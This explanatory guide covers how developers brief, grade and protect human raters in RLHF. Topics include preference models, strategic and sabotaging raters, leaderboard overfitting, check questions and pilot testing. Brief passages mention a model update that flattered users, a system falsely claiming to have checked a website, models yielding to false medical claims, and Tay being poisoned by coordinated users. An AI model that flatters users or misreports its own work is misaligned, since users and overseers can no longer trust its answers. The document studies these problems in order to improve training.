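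The most common assumption in RLHF is that raters choose by partial return, the number of points collected during the recording. An alternative is that they choose by regret, which is how much worse the vehicle's decisions were than the best ones available. In this example, regret is the best total possible at the start, 50 − 6 = 44, minus the best total still possible after the recording.

| Recording | Points so far (partial return) | Best possible from there | Best total | Regret |
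|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: away from the goal, one coin | −2 | 41 | 39 | 5 |
| B: towards the goal, no coin | −3 | 47 | 44 | 0 |

The scores in the Bradley–Terry formula are the partial returns under one assumption and the regrets with a minus sign under the other. With partial return, A's score minus B's is −2 − (−3) = 1, so the algorithm predicts that about 73% of raters will choose A. With regret, the difference is −5, and it predicts that more than 99% will choose B. If raters actually judge decisions and choose B, an algorithm that assumes partial return has to find rewards that make three moves without a coin score higher than three moves with one. It may infer that coins are bad, or that driving on the road near the goal is good in itself.

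The two measures always agree when both recordings start at the same point and run until the task is over, provided chance doesn't affect the outcome. The distinction therefore matters little for most comparisons of chatbot answers, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge, and more for agents and long conversations. For example, if a user asks whether a drug is safe, first asking whether she's pregnant gives her nothing she can use yet, but it may be the best decision.

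### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Researchers usually respond to such a mismatch by looking for a formula that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people choose. All participants first learned what everything on the grid was worth by driving the vehicle around practice maps. The researchers then tested three ways of bringing participants' choices closer to what a particular formula predicts.

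The first displayed each recording's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. This was only a proof of concept, because calculating the number requires the true value of everything that can happen, and a developer who knew that wouldn't need raters. The second taught people to calculate one of the measures, with a worked example and practice. The third changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

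The researchers used the choices to learn a reward function, which gives points to each event on the grid. They then checked how often a vehicle trained on that function drove almost as well as possible. They judged this last result by comparing graphs, not with a statistical test.

| What changed | Intended basis for choices | People with and without the change | Did choices move that way? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
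|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | No, they got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training, then a new grid world | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training, then a new grid world | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
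| Question reworded | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Slightly, p < 0.05 | Yes |
| Question reworded | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Training people to use partial return can make them follow the formula more closely without producing a better system. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of partial return. When two recordings have the same number of moves, adding a point to every move raises both totals equally, so the comparison doesn't change. Such pairs can't show whether driving should lose a few points or gain a few. If the algorithm wrongly learns that driving gains points, the best plan may be to drive around forever and never reach the goal. Only recordings that finish early can show which is right, and just 72 of the 500 pairs included one.

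Training people to use regret worked in the world where they learned it, but not when they moved to a second world with a spaceship and different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new world wore people out. In the second world, participants trained on regret reported significantly more trouble concentrating and following the method than those trained on partial return. Training on regret also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret quite well, and better than the choices of people trained on partial return fitted partial return.

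That last result is a good argument for changing the algorithm first. If people naturally judge decisions, a developer can save a lot of effort by assuming that they do. The researchers reply that a less accurate description of people may still be easier to compute or need less data. Training raters also roughly doubled the length of a session, from about 15 minutes to 30, judging by what the researchers paid.

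Rewording the question is easy, but its effects are hard to control. In a further experiment with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a bad decision could turn out well. One wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people take into account how well things turned out. It shifted their choices in that direction, but not significantly. It also shifted them significantly towards judging decisions, which a different wording was meant to do.

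These results need more caution than the p-values suggest. Outside the first experiment, each group had nine or ten people, who made 50 choices each. The tests compared individual choices, so a few people's habits could have strongly influenced the results. The researchers discarded data from 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment, mostly because they had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the untrained group and only one of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. That experiment also changed the wording of the question, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

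Above all, participants in the grid-world experiments knew exactly what a coin or a crash was worth, while raters comparing two agents' work have to decide how bad it is to leave a gym membership uncancelled. The experiments show that wording and training can change how people turn known values into choices, but not that raters can apply a formula when the values are in dispute.

Telling raters how their answers will be used doesn't steer them if it only clarifies what the question means. "Which agent made better decisions so far?" is a different question from "Which agent has more to show for its work?", and raters should know which one they're answering. The developer would be steering them if it chose the second question because it expected its new version to do better on that one.

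### Raters who try to move the system

A rater who knows how the algorithm works can also use that knowledge to steer it toward the results they want. Many people already do this with recommendation algorithms. Treiman told GovTech that she swipes past some videos quickly so that social media will show her fewer like them.

Suppose five raters score how warm a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Four want 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the fifth wants 8. If everyone is honest, the average is 5. If the fifth rater reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.4, closer to what they want. If the scale had no upper limit, they could report 23 and get exactly 8.

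In a comparison, a rater can exaggerate the same way by marking the warmer answer "significantly better" when it's only slightly better. A rater could exploit Meta's method like this because it required a wider gap between scores when raters expressed a stronger preference. Removing the scale of strength would prevent this, but the rater could still choose the warmer answer when it's less accurate, hoping to balance out colleagues who prefer cold ones.

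*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a system they like better by reporting preferences they don't hold, whatever the other raters report. A looser version lets a rater gain at most a small amount, ε, by misreporting. The definition covers raters who settle on a false set of preferences in advance, not those who flip particular choices after seeing the answers.

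In the warmth example, the developer could get this protection by using the median instead of the average. The median is 5 whether the fifth rater reports 8, 10 or 23. But the median also doesn't reflect how far the result is from what the minority wants. If three raters want 2 and two want 9, the median is 2, while the average is 4.8. Protecting a system from exaggeration can therefore mean giving less weight to sincere strong feelings.

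It's unclear how often paid raters do this. One person among hundreds has little influence, and most have no obvious stake in how warm a chatbot is. Groups with a cause are more worrying. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Those users weren't raters, but they knew the system was learning from them and coordinated easily in public.

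The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst output on purpose wanted to sabotage the training, whereas a strategic rater wants a system that suits their own taste. The contractor had worked for several AI companies and had felt guilty about the work when they started. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material. This is one anonymous account, and nobody has measured how common such sabotage is.

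In a large pool, the contractor was probably right. If 75% of honest raters prefer answer A and a tenth of all raters always pick the answer they think is worse, A still gets 70% of the choices. A would also get 70% if a fifth of raters chose at random instead, so one saboteur does as much damage as two people who aren't paying attention.

A saboteur does much more damage on specialist questions with few raters. If three cardiologists are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If one of them starts choosing the answer they think is worse, that drops to 82.8%. Developers who send difficult questions to small groups of experts get better judgments, but they also give each expert more power over the result.

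Hiding the purpose of the ratings wouldn't have stopped this contractor, since anyone paid to compare chatbot answers can guess it. Comparing raters with one another is more useful. On pairs where 90% of honest raters agree, someone who always picks the worse answer will match the majority only about 10% of the time, and someone who chooses at random about half the time. Exaggeration is much harder to spot, because on clear cases an exaggerator picks the same answer as everyone else and differs mainly in how strong a preference they report.

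### What to tell raters about use

Developers should tell raters, in a sentence or two on the rating screen, that their choices will train a system. Most raters will suspect this anyway, and if developers don't say so, some will act on the suspicion and others won't. The message should describe who will use the system without praising it or naming a rival.

Whoever chooses the training algorithm should read the question before raters see it, to make sure it matches the algorithm's formula. Raters don't need to know the formula themselves. But if the formula treats their answers as judgments of results when they were asked to judge decisions, nobody on the rating side can notice the mistake.

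Telling raters how much weight a strong preference carries shows those inclined to exaggerate which label to choose. But raters who aren't told may use "much better" to mean quite different things. The developer can avoid most of this problem by tying the label to something observable, such as whether a user could be harmed, which also makes misuse easier to recognize. Explaining the weight is less risky if the developer's method limits the influence of any one rater.

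For raters who compare unfinished agent work and apply the company's guide, the note might read:

> Your choices will help train an assistant that many different people will use to manage their accounts. Follow the guide, even where you would prefer something else. These recordings stop before the task is finished. Choose the agent that has made better decisions so far, even if the other has made more visible progress. Mark "much better" only if the other agent did something that could cost the user money or lock them out of an account. Judge each pair on its own, and don't balance your earlier choices or make up for what other raters might do.

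Developers should drop the second sentence for raters whose job is to say what they would want from the system. Those raters could instead read: "Choose the answer you would want the assistant to give you if you had asked this question." This wording doesn't mention company policy or a good example for others, so it may make raters less likely to favor the salmonella warning. Nobody has tested either note, so a developer should compare the choices raters make after reading each one with those they make after reading a neutral version.

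The note also has to stay true. If a company collects ratings only to measure its system and later decides to train on them, those ratings will have come from people who weren't thinking about training. If it moves raters from training the system to measuring it, the ultimatum-game results suggest that a new notice may not undo the habit they formed while training it. For ratings meant to show how ordinary users react, it's safer to hire people who haven't been training the system.

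## Deciding what to keep confidential and what raters are owed

A developer can tell raters that their choices will train a system without telling them how the finished system will be tested. It is usually a mistake for a briefing to name the developer's evaluation targets, which are the tests, leaderboards and metrics it uses to judge a system. Secrecy about the work itself is harder to justify, because raters need to know what they're agreeing to.

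### The standard and the test

Suppose a company is training a system to build web pages and wants it to top a public ranking where visitors compare pages by two systems and vote. Its standard for raters might be "Prefer the page that works, does what the user asked for and is easy to use on a phone." Raters need to know that standard, but if they also hear about the ranking, they may start to guess what its visitors like. A visitor who looks at each page for ten seconds might vote for the one with the animated background, so a rater who wants to help the company might choose it too, even if its checkout button doesn't work.

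Raters who write prompts can do more damage, because their prompts determine what the system is trained on. If they know that visitors to the ranking mostly ask for games, they'll write requests for games, and the training data will contain few of the booking forms that paying customers want. Suppose games make up 70% of requests on the ranking but 20% of customers' requests, and the system succeeds at 50% of games and 60% of everything else. Training mostly on games raises its success rate to 70% on games and lowers it to 58% on everything else. The company sees the success rate on the ranking's requests rise 13.4 points, from 53% to 66.4%, but the rate for customers rises only 2.4 points, from 58% to 60.4%.

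*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured a similar effect on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking where visitors ask any question and vote on two systems' answers. The researchers trained three copies of a small model from Cohere, whose systems also appear in the ranking, and varied only the share of training examples taken from the Arena. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 500 Arena questions with those of a Llama model from Meta. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

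| Training examples from the Arena | Wins against Llama on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two systems' scores shrinks from 1.18 to almost nothing. The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had learned to do well on the Arena without improving in general. That conclusion is less certain than the gain itself, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well a system answers open questions. Part of the gain may be an improvement that users elsewhere would notice too.

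This experiment had no human raters, and nobody seems to have tested what happens when a briefing names a leaderboard. The effect would presumably be weaker if raters had to imagine the leaderboard's questions, but they could also look them up. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 7.3% of the prompts its researchers received from the Arena in December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. A rater who copied questions from the site into a training project would therefore be including some that the leaderboard would use again the next month.

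Scores also rise when a company tests several versions and reports the best. The same researchers entered two identical copies of a model in the Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other systems in between. If the scores follow the Elo scale used in chess, a 17-point gap means that voters would choose the higher-scoring copy 52.4% of the time. A company that picks the best-rated of several versions in its own tests has the same problem, and should have the winner rated again on new prompts before trusting the score.

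### Keeping training and testing apart

It should also use people who produced none of the training data. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT by hiring a second group of raters from the same vendors. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the training raters did. The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the groups they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by raters in the held-out group. The small drop suggests the models had mostly learned preferences the raters shared.

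Held-out raters can't reveal a fault in the guide if they read the same one as everyone else. If the guide wrongly implies that longer answers are better, both groups will reward length and the test will look like a success.

OpenAI also separated the prompts, excluding from its test set any customer whose prompts it had used in training, because one customer's requests tend to resemble each other.

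Separation is harder when a vendor both supplies raters and runs a public test. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), the vendor Scale AI launched a ranking based on votes from contributors in more than 100 countries. Voting is voluntary and unpaid, though contributors get free access to expensive systems. Such a pool could represent ordinary users better than a site that mostly attracts enthusiasts. But anyone who has spent months training one client's system may recognize its answers, and is used to favoring answers that fit that client's guide. Such a vendor should record which systems each contributor has worked on and exclude their votes on those systems.

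Test prompts can also reach raters through the guide. Someone writing the guide who needs an example of a difficult medical question may take one from the test set. Raters then discuss it, write similar prompts and perhaps post it on Slack. Developers can catch this by comparing every example and practice task with the test set before they send out the guide. A search for identical wording will miss paraphrases, so they should also use software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, as the Arena researchers did to find near-copies. If a test prompt has already gone out, the simplest fix is to drop it from the test.

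### Hidden check questions

Check questions are tasks with known answers, which developers mix in with ordinary ones to find out whether raters are reading carefully. Raters should know that these questions exist, but not which ones they are.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested how much it matters that people can't spot the checks. Ninety people recruited online each chose the safer of two answers in nine tasks, two of which were checks. For half of them, the checks looked like any other task. For the rest, a sentence in each check labeled it as an attention check and gave the answer to select. Everyone knew that a check was coming and that passing would earn a bonus worth half their basic pay. The table shows their accuracy on the other seven tasks, which also had fairly clear answers.

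| Type of check | People who passed | People who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labelled | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Hidden checks distinguished careful raters from careless ones slightly better than labelled checks did. Over seven tasks, people who passed and people who failed differed by about 0.8 of a task with hidden checks and 0.5 with labelled ones. With 45 people in each half of the experiment, chance could explain the gap between those two figures. Everyone knew about the checks, so the study can't show whether announcing them makes people more careful.

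The researchers chose their hidden checks from pairs for which a reward model predicted with near certainty which answer people would prefer, and they suggest that experts then review the selection. Developers shouldn't skip this review, because reward models learn from earlier raters. If those raters mostly believed the system's claims to have checked a website, a reward model could predict with near certainty that people would prefer an answer that makes this claim falsely, and the check would penalize raters who knew the claim was false.

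Very easy checks also miss people who are only half trying. In one of Liu and colleagues' models of rater behavior, effort is a number θ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r_A − r_B)))

When θ is 1, this is the usual formula, and when θ is 0, the rater chooses at random. A rater with θ at 0.5 chooses A only 63% of the time on a pair where 75% of careful raters prefer A. But the same rater still gets 99% of checks right when careful raters get 99.99% right. In another of the paper's models, careless raters choose completely at random on some tasks. Someone who did that on half of all tasks would fail a quarter of the checks.

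Easy checks catch raters who skip tasks, but not raters who skim every task. Some checks should therefore depend on a detail that a quick reader would miss, such as a wrong dose in the last paragraph.

Two checks are too few to judge a rater, since a person who clicks at random will pass both a quarter of the time. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, that person passes about 5% of the time, and a careful rater who gets 95% of checks right passes about 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred checks, partly because raters can learn to recognize a small set. At one check in every 20 tasks, even ten checks take 200 tasks, so a developer shouldn't expect to be able to judge a rater on their first day.

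Liu and colleagues assume that raters know how the bonus works and will save effort where they safely can. More checks make the result less dependent on luck, so raters can aim closer to the pass mark for the bonus without much risk of missing it. Extra checks are therefore less useful than they seem. The loss, compared with an ideal arrangement in which the company could see how hard people work, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Going from 25 checks to 100 divides the loss by about 2.4.

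If pay instead rises steadily with the average score on the checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the same increase divides it by four. The company has less control over exactly how careful raters are, but a good reason to prefer this scheme is that the company can explain the whole pay formula without giving raters a threshold to aim at.

Some comparisons are matters of taste and have no correct answer. For these, *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. A developer could repeat a few pairs later with the responses in the opposite order. Raters can't share the correct answers because there aren't any, but someone who always picks the longer response would still pass.

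### Suspected use of AI

A rater who pastes every task into a chatbot will probably pass the easy checks, so vendors also pay people to review raters' work for signs of AI. Cox obtained instructions for these reviewers on OpenAI projects, which include the rule "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." The stated reason is that people who know what reviewers look for can hide their AI use more easily. The instructions tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to use detection software, which they call unreliable. Reviewers also can't use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They watch for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very fast work.

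Developers have a good reason to keep secret the signs they use to detect AI use, because a rater who learns that em dashes gave them away will delete them and carry on. But honest people also repeat words, use dashes and work quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 raters use AI, and that reviewers suspect 80% of those 50 and 5% of everyone else. They would suspect 40 people correctly and about 48 wrongly. When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate reviewer can accuse more honest people than cheats.

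Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. One contractor, who admitted using AI, shared a letter about problems with the "authenticity" of their work. An honest rater who got the same letter wouldn't know what to dispute.

A vendor can let raters defend themselves without revealing its clues, such as the one about dashes. It can identify the tasks in question and ask the rater to talk through two or three of them on a call. It can also have a second reviewer judge the same work without knowing what the first one concluded.

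The rule against using AI must be clear to raters. The document mentions Grammarly and translation tools when it sets out what reviewers can't use, and raters need the same detail. They may also have come from a project with the opposite rule, such as Skywork's, where raters had to use an AI model to check code.

### What raters need to know before they start

Safety ratings can involve reading disturbing material. UCLA Anderson Review cites a TIME investigation into workers in Kenya, typically paid less than $2 an hour, who removed offensive content from text for ChatGPT. Raters who compare answers instead of filtering text can see similar material. Even the nine tasks in Liu and colleagues' study included questions about smuggling weapons across a border and cyberbullying a classmate.

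Before people accept the work, the developer should tell them what kinds of material they'll see and roughly how often. "About one task in ten describes self-harm" lets people decide whether they can do the job, while "some content may be sensitive" doesn't help much. Raters should be able to skip such tasks without losing pay, and have someone to talk to afterwards. Warnings on individual tasks should apply to the pair of answers, since a warning on answer A alone would show the rater which answer is harmful before they've read either.

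Raters also have reasons to care who will benefit from their work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report from a union of workers at Google's parent company and a nonprofit, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. In the survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own. More than half worried about AI's use in surveillance. Some people with these worries would still take the job, but they can't make that choice without knowing what the system is for.

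Raters often don't know which developer their work is for. The research group SOMO links Google and Microsoft to 15 data vendors each. The Nation (2025) reports that about 1,400 people who rate Google's products work for GlobalLogic, the Hitachi company whose contractors rated Gemini. A rater with a complaint about the rating guide may reach a supervisor who didn't write it and can't change it, so the briefing should name someone who can.

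The survey's figures on training and time are directly relevant to the quality of ratings. Of the workers surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to a time estimate thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their work.

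A union has an interest in finding poor conditions, and 160 people in various data jobs can't represent everyone who rates AI answers. But the complaints are consistent with Katya's hurried start on her second job and Google's rule against skipping specialized prompts.

Raters will treat a time estimate as an instruction, even when it conflicts with the guide. If they are told to check every fact but are given three minutes per pair, they will conclude that the company doesn't really expect them to check. They need to know whether going over the estimate reduces their pay or counts against them. They should also be paid for reading the guide. The surveyed workers earned a median of $15 an hour, so two hours of reading would cost about $30 per rater, which is very little compared with the cost of weeks of ratings from people who only skimmed the guide.

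### How much secrecy is reasonable

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a project confidential. A guide may describe features they haven't announced. A list of the system's current mistakes is useful to raters but also to anyone who wants to exploit the system. The ChatGPT users whose conversations Project Lily's contractors read also have a strong claim to privacy.

None of these reasons justifies secrecy about pay, disturbing content or how raters are graded. Yet a broad confidentiality agreement can cover those too, or leave raters unsure whether it does. AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that workers should be able to organize without fear of breaching a confidentiality agreement. The agreement should say what raters may discuss and with whom, including pay and conditions with each other, distressing material with a doctor, and dangerous instructions with a regulator. A rater who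 thinks the guide rewards harmful medical advice should be able to tell a regulator, rather than having to keep quiet or talk anonymously to a journalist.

The client's name is a harder case. Raters who know it can guess which answer the company hopes will win, at least if they recognize the company's style, but they need the name to object to working for that company. As a compromise, a developer could describe the product and its users at the start, rule out uses that people commonly refuse to support, and give its name when the project ends. This wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to one particular company, so the vendor could let raters list companies they won't work for and quietly assign them elsewhere. Raters who represent the public need the name from the beginning so they can judge whether to trust the company with their decision.

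A developer can decline to tell raters which version of the system wrote answer A, but it shouldn't lie about it. If it says that both answers come from the same version and raters find out otherwise, they'll have reason to doubt everything else in the briefing, including the statement that the system can't browse the web. After the project, the developer should explain what it withheld and why, as psychologists do after an experiment that depends on participants not knowing its purpose.

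### Should the public see the instructions?

The instructions given to raters also affect other people. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026) that RLHF combines survey research with content moderation. It collects, filters and aggregates people's judgments, as a survey does, and determines what a system is allowed to produce, as moderation does on a social network. Both fields have expectations about openness, and D'Alonzo and colleagues think that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for outsiders to evaluate the resulting systems properly.

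The two comparisons call for different information. Readers of a survey want to know who answered, what the exact question was, and how the researchers combined the answers. They might also ask whether respondents had real opinions to give, a doubt that Ghafouri and colleagues raise about preference data. People subject to moderation want to know the rules, who wrote them, and how to challenge a decision.

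Many rating projects aren't surveys. When raters apply the company's own standard, their opinions aren't supposed to count, so nobody should complain that they don't represent the population. But this makes the comparison with moderation stronger, because if the company's rules decide what the system learns, the public needs to see those rules. And a company that says its system reflects "human preferences" gives people reason to judge its rating project as a survey.

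Some of this is already public. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) asked ten questions of the public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). The companies mostly explained what form the ratings took, such as choosing between two answers, but said much less about how they selected and trained raters. They all named some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness as their goals, but often left it unclear who had chosen these goals and rarely said which took priority when they conflicted. Chalkidis also found that the companies disclosed less in recent documents than in earlier ones.

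Chalkidis worked alone and from published documents, so the results describe what companies had disclosed by September 2025, not what they told their raters. Still, the missing order of priorities is one of the most useful things a developer could publish, because it can determine which answer raters should prefer.

A published specification of how a system should behave covers only part of what outsiders need to know. It may leave out the question on the rating screen, the scale, the worked examples and the rule for ties, all of which can change what raters choose. For example, someone who had read only OpenAI's specification before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users couldn't have known that the company had no separate test for sycophancy.

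Publishing a whole guide carries some risks. A person who wants dangerous answers could study its borderline cases to learn how to phrase a request. Competitors could copy years of work on difficult examples. The guide may also end up in the training data for later systems, which could then learn what raters look for as well as what a good answer is.

These risks mostly come from specific parts of a guide. A list of prompts on which the system currently gives in could help someone get bomb-making instructions, whereas knowing that accuracy comes before warmth would not. If a system learns that rule from a public document, it has learned something the developer wanted to teach it. Developers can publish the definitions, priorities, question wording and a selection of ordinary examples, and hold back check questions, test prompts and current weaknesses. They should date each version so that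 readers can tell which systems it helped to train.

A developer could publish its rating guide when it releases the system, which would protect unannounced features. It could also report who the raters were, how often they disagreed and how many ratings it discarded. Published guides should stay online, unlike the InstructGPT instructions that OpenAI deleted. Guides can also leak, as some of Project Lily's did, and then journalists choose which passages the public sees. A developer that publishes its own guide can at least supply the context.

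Outside readers might also improve the guide. A reader in Kenya, for example, could have pointed out that the American hotline in the instructions for self-harm answers is no use there. It's hard to say how many people would read a rating guide closely enough to find such mistakes. But if a developer would be embarrassed to publish a rule, it should probably ask why it is training a system to follow that rule.

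### What to say, and when

The table covers raters who compare answers to train a system. Raters who test the finished system need the same information about pay, content and grading.

| Item | When to tell raters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The standard, its priorities and worked examples | Before they start | They can't apply it otherwise |
| Disturbing content, how often it appears and how to skip it | Before they accept the work | They need to decide whether they can do the job |
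| What the system is for, who will use it and that ratings will train it | Before they accept the work | They may object, and it can affect their choices |
| Pay, time estimates, grading and how to appeal | Before they accept the work | These affect their income and how carefully they can work |
| The existence of check questions | Before they start | It is part of how the company grades them |
| Which AI tools they can use | Before they start | The rules differ between projects |
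| The client's name | At the start if they represent the public, otherwise by the end | It can hint at the result the company wants |
| Which version wrote each answer, and which result the company expected | Afterwards | Either could bias a comparison |
| The leaderboard or metric the company wants to do well on | After the company has tested the system | Raters may write prompts and choose answers to suit it |
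| Answers to check questions | After retiring the question | Feedback helps, but the question no longer works as a check |
| Test prompts | Never, while the test is in use | They could end up in the training data |
| Clues that reviewers use to spot AI | Never, but identify the tasks in question | Cheats could hide the clues, but honest raters need to defend themselves |
| Users' names and contact details | Never | Users have a right to privacy |

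## Testing a briefing before relying on it

Even a briefing that contains only true facts and sensible rules can mislead raters, and its writer is unlikely to notice. A developer can check for this by giving the old and new versions to different raters and comparing their choices before using them to train a system. The two versions of the instructions for the candle seller's question are convenient for such a test. The first draft called for answers that were "accurate, helpful and appropriately warm", while the rewrite put accuracy first and treated unfounded praise as a mistake.

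### Start with a few interviews

Before paying for an experiment, the developer should ask a few raters what they think each instruction means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could apply their own meaning consistently for months, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 interviews for the most thorough studies, but a handful will probably reveal the worst misunderstandings in time to fix them before the pilot.

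The interviewer can ask each rater to put a rule in their own words and then judge a few pairs aloud. For the rewritten instruction, the interviewer can ask what would make praise unfounded. A rater who answers "an exclamation mark" needs another worked example.

Raters should think aloud while they decide, because their explanations afterwards are less reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

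### Randomize the raters, not the tasks

A comparison of the old and new briefings is unreliable if the same people use one for half the tasks and the other for the rest, because what they learned from the first will affect how they rate under the second. A rater who has learned to treat praise as a claim will keep noticing empty praise, much as people in the ultimatum-game experiments kept their habits after they had stopped training an AI.

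Fresh tasks don't stop raters from remembering earlier instructions. The three-way comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a separate set of pairs for each method, which only kept raters from relying on remembered answers.

Software should therefore randomly assign each rater to one of the two briefings. Both groups should then judge the same pairs over the same days, for the same pay. They also need identical screens, because layout alone changed people's labels in the experiment by Kern and colleagues.

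The groups need separate chat channels too, or someone will post the new rule where everyone can read it. Giving whole teams the same briefing would also prevent leaks, but it requires many more raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a cluster, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Randomizing individuals within each team avoids most of this loss, because both briefings are then tested on people with the same supervisors and habits.

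The developer should set its rules for excluding raters before the test, and also report the result with everyone included. If a long briefing makes impatient people quit, those who stay will look more careful whether or not the briefing helped them.

The choice of pairs also matters, because a pilot can measure only preferences between things that differ. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared two public datasets whose participants had the same instruction to start conversations about values. In one, PRISM, 21 models wrote the answers, which differed mainly in style, tone and whether they refused. In the other, a single model wrote four deliberately varied answers, which differed more in content. If no pair makes raters choose between praise and accuracy, the pilot can't show whether the new rule about praise works.

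### How many raters a pilot needs

Suppose that 60% of choices under the old draft favor the less flattering answer, and the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. If every judgment were independent, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470 judgments

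The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Judgments by one rater aren't independent, because someone who dislikes flattery will dislike it in every response they judge. The usual correction multiplies n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. Each group then needs about 3,600 judgments, or 120 raters.

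| Judgments per rater | Design effect | Judgments per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | about 2,130 | about 213 |
| 30 | 2.45 | about 3,600 | about 120 |
| 100 | 5.95 | about 8,700 | about 87 |

Recruiting more raters helps more than having each rater work longer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to repeated ratings by AI models, and points out that correlated ratings, however many there are, can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.05, each rater's ratings count as at most 20 independent ones, so this pilot needs at least 74 people per group however long they work.

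The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured how closely the judgments of RLHF raters are correlated. A developer should estimate the figure from its own past ratings, because a correlation of 0.10 would raise the requirement from 120 raters to 191. Detecting a bigger effect takes far fewer raters, about 29 per group for a rise from 60% to 70%.

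Similar tasks also provide less information than varied ones. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of AI models that yield to false medical claims, used 480 items based on 10 medical questions and allowed for the overlap when choosing its sample size. A rating pilot should cover many topics, since hundreds of pairs about small businesses would show little about how the rule works on medical advice.

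The developer can calculate each rater's share of less flattering choices and compare the two groups' averages. The sample size is then 240 raters rather than 7,200 judgments, because judgments by the same rater are not independent.

### What small reward models can add

The developer should next train a small reward model on each group's choices, using the same starting model and settings, and have both models score new pairs that neither group rated. This shows whether the briefings still make a difference after training. Repeating the training several times is worthwhile because chance affects each run. *Skywork-Reward-V2* treats a gain of 0.1 points in one of its comparisons as possibly due to chance.

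The obvious measure is accuracy, or how often each model matches raters' choices, but it can miss an important difference. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's public comparisons, then trained reward models on them. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but flipped 11% of the model's preferences. Accuracy can change little because flips that correct errors offset flips that introduce them. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving once Wu had reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

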